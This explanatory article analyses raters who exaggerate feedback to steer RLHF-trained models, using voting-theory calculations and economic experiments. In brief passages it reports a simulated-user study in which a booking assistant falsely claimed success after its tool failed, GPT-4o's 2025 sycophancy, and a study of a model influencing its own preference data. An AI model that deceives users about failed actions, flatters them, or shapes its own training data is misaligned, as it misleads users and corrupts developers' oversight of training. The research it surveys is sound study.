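# Raters who exaggerate their feedback to steer an AI model: incentives, evidence and what a training pipeline should do

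## How ratings train a model, and what counts as strategic feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. A rater is anyone whose judgement is used in that training, whether a paid annotator who compares answers or a user who presses the thumbs-down button under a reply.

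The method assumes that raters report what they think. But a rater who knows how the ratings are used can instead give the rating that will change the model most. Some people would do this out of malice or for private gain. Others are harder to classify because they would misreport their opinions to try to make the model better for everybody.

### From a rating to a change in behaviour

Developers start from a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then train it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this stage works for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

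Training requires far more of these ratings than people could supply, so people rate only a sample of responses. The developer uses those ratings to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how good a response is. The reward model then scores the AI model's responses during training.

Human ratings come in several forms. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. With a score, say from 0 to 10, the rater also shows how good they think an answer is. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the rater approves or disapproves of a single answer.

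Pairwise choices contain no numbers, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the gap is 1, and about 88% when the gap is 2. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gap from the share of raters who prefer A. The gap is about 1.1 if 75% of raters prefer A, 2.2 if 90% do, and 4.6 if 99% do.

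The developer adjusts the reward model one batch of comparisons at a time. Each comparison raises the score of the answer the rater chose and lowers the score of the other. The strength of the adjustment equals one minus the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 2, a rater who picks A causes an adjustment of strength 0.12, and a rater who picks B causes one of strength 0.88, about seven times as large. Each comparison also affects the scores of answers that nobody rated, because the reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. If it learns to score one flattering answer lower, it will probably score similar answers lower too.

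The developer then trains the AI model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to give sensible scores. Direct preference optimisation pursues the same objective without a reward model, by directly raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not come in pairs, so *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a good or bad label on each conversation. A developer can also leave the AI model unchanged, have it write several answers to each prompt, and show the user the one with the highest reward.

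### Where people still rate

Much of this grading no longer needs a person. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a calculation comes out right, and a second AI model can judge an answer against written principles. But people still do some of it. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers, through data work platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, which could include preferences from AI graders as well as people.

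The clearest public evidence that user ratings can affect a model's behaviour comes from an accident in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. This early assessment blamed several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Ratings can also influence whether a model is launched. According to the same account, OpenAI first tries a candidate model on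 a small number of users and looks at their ratings, among other measures. Those trials had looked good for this update, and OpenAI launched it despite the doubts of some of its expert testers.

Automatic checks can't settle questions of tone, tact or flattery, so a rater who cares about these qualities has reason to think their ratings will influence the model.

### The zero out of ten

Suppose a rater scores a model's answers from 0 to 10. A user has asked about a business plan, and the model's reply gives sound advice but opens with an undeserved compliment. The rater finds the reply slightly flattering and otherwise good, so their honest score would be 7. But they know that the scores train the model, and they think it flatters too much, so they enter 0.

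This rater's sincere rating, the one that answers the question asked according to their own judgment, would have been a 7. The 0 is strategic feedback, a rating that differs from the sincere one because of the effect the rater expects it to have on the model. Strategic feedback is well-intentioned if the rater wants to make the model better for others, not to gain privately or do damage.

A rating is strategic if the rater would have given a different one had they believed it would not be used for training. If this rater were told that the batch was going into an archive, the score would go back to 7. Another rater may think unearned praise disqualifies an answer. That rater would enter 0 for the archive too, so the 0 is sincere, even if it looks harsh.

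The test has to hold effort fixed, because people who believe that their work trains nothing may stop trying, and a rating that changes out of boredom is not strategic. It also has to hold the question fixed, because some sincere judgements depend on what the rater believes about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming participants with different beliefs about an agent's capabilities produced a statistically significant change in their stated preferences. For example, a rater with no wish to steer training can judge a short path beside a steep drop to be a good choice for a sure-footed robot but a bad one for a clumsy robot. The paper also argues that raters should ideally judge with an eye to the best behaviour that training could achieve. A rater who follows such an instruction is thinking about training but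 still answering the question asked. A rating is strategic when raters shift their answer because of the effect they expect the rating itself to have.

### What it is easily confused with

Most of the literature on bad ratings concerns raters who aren't trying to steer the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters who make mistakes, who take length for helpfulness, who prefer a fluent wrong answer, or whose standards drift over time. For drift it recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. These would do little about a rater who gives a zero to an answer they know deserves a 7, because that rater can still score accurately on a calibration task. Exaggerating also requires a real opinion, which many raters apparently lack. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings often express no genuine preference,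 and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their choice.

Mistaking honest disagreement for strategic feedback would be the most harmful confusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that one user will welcome a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that in some tasks no single preference is correct. A developer who deletes every extreme score to catch exaggerators also deletes the scores of people who really do hold extreme views, because an honest zero and an exaggerated zero look identical in the data.

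Data poisoning is closer to well-intentioned exaggeration because it meets the same test. Someone who rewards dangerous answers so that the model will give more of them also chooses ratings for their effect, but with a different aim. Williams and colleagues list four reasons why user feedback can be imperfect: a desire for validation, short-sightedness, ignorance of what the chatbot actually did, and malicious steering. The list leaves out well-intentioned raters who exaggerate, although they use the same technique as malicious raters and a filter that looks only at ratings would have trouble telling the two apart.

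*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that each rater has underlying preferences and that individual labels reflect them with some randomness. It defines misreporting as labelling throughout as if one had different preferences. This definition excludes raters who flip single labels after the fact, because a flip may correct a mistake rather than manipulate the model. Strategic feedback in this sense is a policy applied across labels, so one odd label is weak evidence of it.

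### Is this reward tampering?

People sometimes call this practice reward tampering, a term with an established meaning. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the reward that would encourage the task people intend from the reward the system observes. A reward process connects the two. It consists of a reward function, the information that feeds it, and often some way for a user to update it. Tampering is inappropriate influence on that process by the learning system, or agent. The term excludes gaming, where the agent leaves the process alone and finds an unintended way to score well.

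Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user's square, which corrects it. Other squares switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between minus one and plus one whenever the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to plus one and collects everything.

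Part of this carries over to human raters. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the reward function when it breaks one of the conditions under which the user hopes the actual reward function will come to match the intended one. In a feedback pipeline, one such condition is plausibly that raters answer the question they were asked, and a strategic rater breaks it. The developer still reads the reward model's score as an estimate of how good people find an answer, but the score now partly reflects how strongly some raters wanted to steer the model.

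The rest of the comparison fails. Everitt and colleagues stipulate that the user enters the correct values, so an agent that goes to the user's square on the grid to have its reward corrected is behaving well. A strategic rater is like a user who enters plus five for diamonds because somebody else keeps setting the number too low. That may be unwise, but the agent has done nothing, and the user was entitled to set the number.

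The remedies that Everitt and colleagues propose show the mismatch too, because they all redesign the agent so that tampering no longer helps it. One design judges each plan by the agent's current reward function and ignores the effect of later changes to that function. On the grid, this agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. But if its raters exaggerate, it will accept the exaggerated reward.

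A newer and similar-sounding term, alignment tampering, also puts the distortion on the model's side. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) uses it for cases in which a model influences the preference data that will be used to train it. This can happen because people compare the model's own answers, and each comparison records which answer is better but not why. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had otherwise similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41% of the training pairs, the chosen answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. After training on those pairs, the share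 of answers with the word rose from 19% to 100%. A survey of human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and keyword, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Their raters were sincere, and the skew came from the answers the model offered them. With strategic feedback, the raters cause the skew, and they can do so even when the model's answers are ordinary.

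Both problems are worse because a score doesn't include the rater's reason. The rater who entered 0 objected to one sentence of praise, but the score applies to the whole reply, including its sound advice. For example, if flattering replies also tend to be well organised, a run of zeros may teach the reward model to mark down good organisation. The experiment did not test this, but it is the same mechanism in reverse. A sincere 7 is also flawed, because it applies to the unearned compliment as well as the advice. The form gives the rater no way to say "good answer, drop the first line", and exaggeration is a crude substitute.

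### An incentive problem among the principals

Economists call the party who gives instructions the principal and the party who carries them out the agent. Worries about AI systems usually concern the agent. For example, Williams and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and a booking assistant learned to claim success after its booking tool had failed, because users who heard about the error tended to give negative feedback. Those users gave sincere ratings but were deceived, and the problem would not have arisen with a model that had no tendency to exploit its raters.

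Raters are principals, and many of them share one model but want different things from it. In April 2025, a rater who disliked flattery had their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pooled with other people's, which sometimes favoured it. In deciding how to rate, that person would consider the other raters and what the developer does with all the ratings, not the model's motives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise defines strategyproofness as a property of the procedure that turns everyone's data into a trained model. A procedure is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

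A model that follows its feedback more faithfully does not reduce exaggeration, and may make it more tempting, because raters can influence such a model more. What a rater stands to gain depends on choices the developer makes: the rating form, the rule for combining ratings, the payment, and whether it asks raters to measure, vote or teach.

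## Working out what a rater gains by exaggerating

The simplest pipeline to analyse is one in which raters give scores and the developer averages them. An economic model older than RLHF fits this case well. In *Communication for Public Goods*, Kawamura (2008) studied a well-meaning decision maker who consults several people about something they will all share, such as the pace of a lecture course. A student who finds the lectures slightly slow may call them very slow to have more effect on the teacher.

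### One small weight among several

Each of n people has an ideal outcome θ between 0 and 1, and knows only their own. If the decision maker chooses y, a person with ideal θ loses (y − θ)², which grows faster the further y is from θ. The decision maker wants to minimize the total loss, which she would do by setting y to the average of everyone's θ. She can't observe the ideals, so she infers each one from that person's message and sets y to the average of what she infers.

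Nobody here is hostile. If she consulted only one person, the two of them would want the same outcome, and that person would tell her the truth. The trouble starts with the second person, because each message then counts for only 1/n of the result. Kawamura assumes that ideals are spread evenly over the scale, so each person expects the others to average ½. Someone who reports m, and whom the decision maker believes, therefore expects

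y = m/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ½

Suppose five raters score on a scale from 0 to 10, the outcome is the mean of their scores, and each rater expects the other four to average 5. A rater whose ideal outcome is 8 expects only 5.6 if they report 8. They would have to report 20 to expect an outcome of 8, but the scale stops at 10, so their best report is 10, which raises the expected outcome to 6. A rater whose ideal is 6 expects 5.2 from an honest report and exactly 6 from reporting 10.

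If everyone reported honestly and the decision maker believed them, every person whose ideal was not exactly in the middle would gain by overstating it. Kawamura proves this for any group of two or more. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour).

A decision maker who understands the incentive will not take a 10 literally, so raters exaggerate more. *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews* describes this effect in online ratings. Readers discount extreme reviews, so each review has less influence, and reviewers have more reason to be extreme. Kawamura points to the large numbers of one-star and five-star reviews, though the same pattern would appear if people with strong feelings were more likely to write reviews.

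The escalation ends in coarse messages. In the most informative equilibrium for five raters, everyone with an ideal above about 5.3 sends the same top message, and everyone below about 4.7 sends the same bottom one. These two groups contain about 94% of raters. The decision maker reads the top message as 7.6, the average ideal of the people who send it. Raters between 4.7 and 5.3 sort themselves into narrower and narrower groups, so she learns their ideals fairly precisely. She learns only which side everyone else is on, which she could also have learned from a yes-or-no question.

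The model assumes that raters know how opinions are distributed. Kawamura also considers raters who don't know this and exaggerate less because they treat their own opinion as partial evidence of what others think. In a group of five whose reports the decision maker believes, such a rater who wants 6 would report 8 instead of 10. This effect shrinks as the group grows, and among 100 raters, anyone with an ideal above about 5.1 would report 10.

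Kawamura's model assumes that people care about their own ideals and would not change them on learning what the others think, which matters a good deal for well-intentioned raters. In Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, each player instead holds one piece of evidence. All agree that the outcome should follow the average of the evidence, except that each player also has a personal bias k. Leaving aside the ends of the scale, a player in a group of n does best to shift their report by n × k, plus whatever offsets the exaggeration they expect from others. With five players, someone who wants the outcome one point above the average of the evidence adds five points to their report, before any such offset. In the paper's symmetric groups, the player with no bias reports truthfully.

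Whether a well-meaning rater gains by exaggerating depends on how they view the other raters' scores. A rater who treats those scores as evidence about what helps users, and their average as the best available guide, has no reason to shift the average, but a rater who thinks the others are failing to notice flattery does have a reason to shift it.

### Five raters and a mean

Taking the mean of raters' scores does not correct for exaggeration. Suppose five raters score how cautious a model's medical answers should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer trains the model towards the mean. The scores they actually consider ideal are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, so the mean is 5.6 if they all report sincerely.

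The rater at 8 reports 10 instead, which raises the mean to 6.0 and cuts that rater's loss from 5.76 to 4.00. The exaggeration works if nobody else reacts. But suppose the others see the new mean and respond one at a time, each reporting the number that brings the mean closest to their own ideal.

| Change | Reports | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 5.6 |
| The rater at 8 reports 10 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 6.0 |
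| The rater at 4 reports 0 | 0, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 5.2 |
| The rater at 6 reports 10 | 0, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 6.0 |
| One rater at 5 reports 0 | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5.0 |

The rater at 4 needs the five reports to total 20, but the other four already total 26, so that rater reports 0, which still isn't low enough. The rater at 6 needs a total of 30 and the others total 20, so that rater reports 10. The first rater at 5 needs a total of 25 and the others already total 25, so that rater reports 0. After that, nobody can improve their position, because both raters at 5 have the result they want and the other three are already at an end of the scale. The two raters at 5 could also have reported 2.5 each, or any other pair that sums to 5.

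The order in which the raters move doesn't affect the final mean. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that the equilibrium mean is unique and gives a formula for it. With five equally weighted raters on this scale, it is the median of their ideals and the fixed numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. Here the nine numbers are 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 8, so the equilibrium mean is 5.

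The rater who first exaggerated wanted more caution but got less than if everyone had reported honestly. That rater's loss has risen from 5.76 to 9, and the group's total loss from 9.2 to 11. Still, the five would not all agree to go back to honest reporting, because the rater at 4 and both raters at 5 prefer 5.0 to 5.6.

The developer also loses information. Reports of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 suggest a deeply divided group, although every ideal lies between 4 and 8. The raters with ideals of 6 and 8 both report 10, so the developer can't tell them apart. If the fifth rater's ideal had been 10, the sincere mean would have been 6.0, but the strategic mean would still be 5.0. Rausser and colleagues find the same bunching in their model, where only the ends of the scale stop players from exaggerating further. In equilibrium, at most one player never reports an end of the scale.

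### How far the mean can drift

Renault and Trannoy also calculate how far strategic reporting can move the mean in a large group whose members all know one another's ideals and respond to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, a sincere mean of μ gives a strategic mean between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ, so a sincere mean of 5 out of 10 can shift to anywhere between about 2.9 and 7.1.

They put the largest possible drift at 0.21 of the scale, but their own bounds allow 0.25. Suppose half the raters want 0 and half want 5, for a sincere mean of 2.5. Those who want 0 can't go any lower, so when those who want 5 report 10, the mean rises to 5, a drift of a quarter of the scale. Raters with more room between their ideal and the end of the scale have the advantage. This is also why the five-rater mean fell, since the rater at 8 could add only two points, while the rater at 4 could take away four and each rater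 at 5 could take away five.

These limits assume that everyone in the group exaggerates as far as it benefits them. Renault and Trannoy mention an experiment on mean voting by Marchese and Montefiori, in which participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences and the outcome fell between the predictions for sincere and strategic voting.

One possible reason is that each person's gain shrinks quickly as the pool grows. In the group of five, the first rater to exaggerate gained 1.76. In a pool of 500 with the same mix of ideals, an identical exaggeration would move the mean by 0.004 and gain the rater about 0.02. In the models, raters lose nothing by misreporting, so any gain is enough to make them exaggerate, and more raters means more exaggeration. If raters dislike misreporting even slightly, a large pool could contain less of it than a small one.

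### Exaggerating with pairwise choices

Raters making pairwise choices can't give an extreme score, but they can still exaggerate by choosing one side more often than they prefer it. Suppose ten raters contribute equal numbers of comparisons between a cautious style of medical answer, A, and a brisker one, B. Each sincerely prefers A in 60% of comparisons, because some questions call for caution and others don't. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

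One rater decides that the model should be more cautious and always picks A. The pooled share rises to 64%, since the other nine still pick A 60% of the time. The gap becomes ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.58, which is about 42% wider than before. In a pool of a hundred, one such rater would add only 0.02 to the gap.

The result also depends on how much room a rater has to exaggerate. A rater who always picked B would move their own share by 60 percentage points instead of 40, and the gap would fall to 0.16.

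Later training can magnify the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an ideal case in which training reaches its objective exactly. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(β × gap), where β is larger the less the developer penalises drift from the starting model. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often and β were 5, B's share of these answers after training would be 12% under sincere ratings and 5% with the one exaggerator.

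Exaggerating also destroys some useful detail. The rater's sincere labels would have shown which questions deserve a brisk answer and which call for caution. The exaggerated labels favour caution everywhere, so a reward model trained on them will be slightly worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

### Burying a rival answer

With more than two answers, a rater can also gain by misreporting how a rival to their preferred answer compares with answers they don't care about. This works because of how the pooled reward model ranks answers when raters disagree.

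Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model gives one answer a higher reward than another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The Borda count comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below them. For model answers, the equivalent is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives.

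Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry model fitted as well as possible to the data ranks answers by reward in the same order as their actual average win rates. At the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate always rises with the reward, so the two orders must agree.

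An example shows how this rewards insincerity. Five raters rank four answers to a medical question: A is careful and long, B is careful and short, C is vague, and D is wrong. Three raters rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. First place earns three points, second place two and third place one, so A gets the highest reward with 13 points, followed by B with 12, C with 5 and D with none.

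One of the two raters who favour B now reports B, C, D, A. The rater still ranks B above A, but now also ranks A below a vague answer and a wrong one. A falls to 11 points and B, still on 12, gets the highest reward, even though three of the five raters prefer A to B.

If every rater insincerely ranks the rival answer last, the outcome is worse for all of them. The three who favour A report A, C, D, B, and the two who favour B report B, C, D, A. A then has 9 points, B has 6 and D has 5, while the vague answer C has 10. Training would favour C, which nobody sincerely ranked above third.

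This weakness is well known among voting theorists. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences, to which Borda belonged, tried his rule and abandoned it because members could manipulate it. But other rules can be worse. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure a lie by the number of extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot that would always serve that voter at least as well. Under Borda this number is never more than m − 2, where m is the number of options, however many people vote. In the example with four answers the limit is two, and two more sincere ballots from raters who favour B would have put B ahead. No rule that treats voters equally and lets any option win can guarantee a lower limit for electorates of every size.

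That guarantee is less reassuring for a language model, which can write an enormous number of answers to one prompt. But each rater sees only a few of them and can't unfairly mark down a rival answer in comparisons they never receive.

The Borda result also describes an ideal case, in which Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward that can take any value for each answer separately. A real reward model has limited data and can't set each answer's reward separately. Some developers also reduce each comparison to its majority winner before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces Copeland's rule instead, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Berker and colleagues find that under rules that depend only on majority contests and treat all options alike, a single lie can be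 worth at least n − 2 sincere votes, where n is the number of voters.

### What the rater has to know

The standard definition of manipulation in voting theory assumes that the manipulator knows everyone else's ballot. Raters seldom know each other's reports, but they need less information when the reports are averaged. Renault and Trannoy show that only the combined report of the others matters, and a rater far from the mean needs only a rough idea of it. The rater at 8 in the group of five does best by reporting 10 as long as the others' reports average 7.5 or less.

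A second paper, *It's Not All Black and White* (2025), makes the idea of sufficient knowledge precise by counting how many other people's reports someone must know before a safe manipulation exists. A manipulation is safe if it might help the manipulator and can't leave them worse off than the truth, whatever the people they know nothing about report. The rater at 8 can safely report 10 after learning that one colleague reported 4 and another reported 5, because the mean would be only 7.8 even if the remaining two both reported 10. Knowing only about the 4 would not be enough. If the other three all reported 10, exaggerating would raise the mean to 8.8, which is further from the rater's 8 than the 8.4 an honest report would give.

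Raters nearer the middle need better information about what the others will report. Against four honest colleagues, the rater at 6 should report 8, which brings the mean to exactly 6. But if the rater at 8 has already switched to 10, reporting 8 brings the mean to 6.4, and an honest 6 would have brought it to 6. Two raters who want to move the mean in the same direction can overshoot because neither knows what the other is doing.

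Burying a rival takes even more knowledge. The rater has to know which answers are close to winning, that the developer pools comparisons in a way that makes burying work, and that too few other people will promote the bad answers used to bury the rival for one of them to win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that contributors who understand the combining rule can influence the result both by how they label and by which comparisons they provide. It also cautions that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible answers are practically endless and the model changes while people are rating it.

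Raters who exaggerate will find it hardest to predict how a change in reward will affect the model's behaviour. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that existing training methods can be manipulated, and it assumes that raters care about the final model, not the reward estimates along the way. Raters can't easily tell from the rating form how the two are linked. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this link for one kind of flattery, in which a model endorses a belief that the user has expressed. To a first approximation, training increases this behaviour if the starting model's answers that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than its answers that don't. A rater who gives a flattering answer 0 out of 10 therefore reduces flattery only by reducing that difference. To predict whether the score will do so, the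 rater would need to know what else the model's flattering answers have in common, and an ordinary user sees only a handful of them.

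## Experiments with people who know they are training an AI

Raters seldom know enough to calculate exactly how their ratings will change a model, but knowing that they are training one might still change how they behave. Two research groups have studied this with simple games played for money, in which the players believed an AI would learn from their choices.

### Turning down money to train a fairer AI

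In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 participants responded to 24 offers to split $10. Half the offers came from an AI partner and half from another person, and the responder's share ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would encounter in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants also saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the AI was learning from the offer. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

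Players who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, but rejected fair offers about as often as other players did. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about three times in a thousand (F = 8.97, p = 0.003). For unfair offers, the gap between the groups was roughly a third of a standard deviation. It made no difference whether the offer came from an AI or a person.

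Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. The researchers paid out 5% of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less principled with more at stake. But a rater who enters 0 instead of 7 usually gives up no money, so the low stakes make the game more like rating.

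These players also had a selfish reason to want a fair AI, because they expected to face it later, when the bonus would be three times as large. Kool first explained the result this way to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, saying that players gave up a little money so they could "cash in" next time.

A second experiment, with 335 people, tested that explanation by telling one group that only other participants would encounter the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training the AI for themselves (p = 0.69 for the difference), and both groups rejected more than the control group did. The effect was nearly twice as large as in the first experiment and extended to offers of $4, which the researchers had classed as fair.

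This looks a lot like well-intentioned strategic feedback, since people accepted a small loss to make an AI treat strangers better. TRIADS describes another version in which nobody in the study would meet the trained AI, and the results were similar, so people were probably not hoping that others would return the favour by training a fair AI for them. The similar results also raise a doubt about altruism, because people kept rejecting unfair offers when nobody in the study stood to benefit.

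*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In one experiment, the researchers removed a webcam icon in case players were behaving well because they felt watched. People still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. Players could still have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

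The change in behaviour also lasted. Participants returned two or three days later to play again, and the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one before still played as they had in the first session. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, though the first session took only about five minutes, which is little time to form one. The first session may instead have changed what these people regarded as an acceptable offer, in which case their later rejections were sincere.

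This persistence complicates the test for strategic feedback. Suppose a developer tells its current raters that the next batch will be archived rather than used for training, and their scores don't change. They may be sincere, or they may still be exaggerating as they did when they were training the model. The developer would need to compare them with new raters who have never believed they were training anything.

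### Calculation or intuition?

In the experiments described so far, players who wanted fairness and players who wanted money later would often make the same choice, because rejecting low offers teaches an AI proposer to make better ones. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated the two motives by reversing the AI's role. Across three experiments, they told some players that in a follow-up session the AI would respond to proposals from either the players themselves or other participants.

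Someone who will be making proposals to the AI should want it to accept low offers. This gives them two reasons to accept $2 out of $10 themselves. They get the $2, and they help to train an AI that may let them keep $8 next time. If they reject the offer, they get nothing now and help to train an AI that may turn down their own low offers.

People rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues think this suggests that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. Kool had already leaned towards this view after the 2024 experiments, telling WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", though the researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

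Researchers debated why players reject offers long before there were experiments in which players knew they were training an AI. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) note that most researchers interpret these rejections as a preference for fair treatment rather than as strategy, and describe a debate over whether intuition or reflection produces them. People who do better on tests of cognitive reflection tend to accept more offers, which fits the view that rejections come from intuition.

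The 2025 experiments count against the idea that most people were training the AI for profit, but people who did not maximise their own earnings could still have been teaching it on purpose. A player might think an AI ought to refuse stingy offers, especially when strangers will be making them, and reject low offers to teach it to do so.

*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) provides some evidence that people think about how their choices will affect the AI. In the first experiment, some players could choose whether to let an AI train on their choices, and whether to read how the AI would use those choices to learn to play with future participants. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. If knowing about the training alone triggered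 an intuitive response, the people who skipped the information should also have rejected more unfair offers.

People chose whether to read the disclosure, however, so those who did may already have been more concerned about fairness. In a second experiment, people spent about as long reading brief disclosures as detailed ones, and both changed their behaviour by similar amounts. A developer whose users can skip such a notice may therefore be collecting a large amount of data from people who behave as usual and a smaller amount from people who have read the notice and adjusted their behaviour.

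Together, the experiments show that people often choose differently when they know they are training an AI. They don't show that these choices are strategic, meaning that people make them because of the effect they expect to have on the AI. A person might become stricter because being a trainer feels like a responsibility.

A rater who exaggerates because they expect to gain from it should stop when there is nothing to gain, for instance if an extreme score counts no more than a moderate one. But a rater who has become stricter out of a sense of duty would carry on, because they never considered the gain. A developer might have more success with that rater by changing how it describes the task.

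### Sharing the training with other people

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) told all participants that they were training an algorithm and varied how much each person's data mattered. They used dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The 127 dictators, recruited from a student subject pool in Frankfurt, each made 30 choices between two divisions of points, which the researchers later converted into euros. Both players had earned the points beforehand by doing the same tedious tasks. One option was usually better for the dictator and often worse for the partner.

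An algorithm then learned from the choices and made a 31st choice, which determined half of the pair's pay. In the baseline, it learned from one dictator and decided for that dictator's own pair. In the other treatments, the dictator trained the algorithm for a different pair, shared the training with one other dictator, or supplied 1% of the data, with the rest coming from 99 earlier players. The table shows how often dictators took the selfish option when the two players' interests conflicted.

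| Dictator's share of the training data | Whose pay the algorithm decided | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| All | Own pair | 66.0% |
| All | Another pair | 68.5% |
| Half | Own pair and another pair | 80.1% |
| 1% | Own pair | 80.3% |

Dictators who shared the training were more selfish. Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators gave to their partner's payoff. For a dictator who has more than the partner, the model is

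value = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff

The estimated β was 0.39 for dictators who were the only source of data for their own pair, and 0.25 for those who supplied 1% of it. A dictator with a β of 0.39 will give up one point if the partner gains at least 1.5, but with a β of 0.25 the partner has to gain about 3.

Dictators who supply little of the data might take more now because they can't do much to influence their own later pay and want to compensate, or because they feel less responsible for what the algorithm does. Klockmann and colleagues favour the second explanation because dictators who trained the algorithm only for another pair, and so also couldn't influence their own later pay, were about as generous as those who trained it for themselves. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) reach the same conclusion in the version published in the *European Economic Review*.

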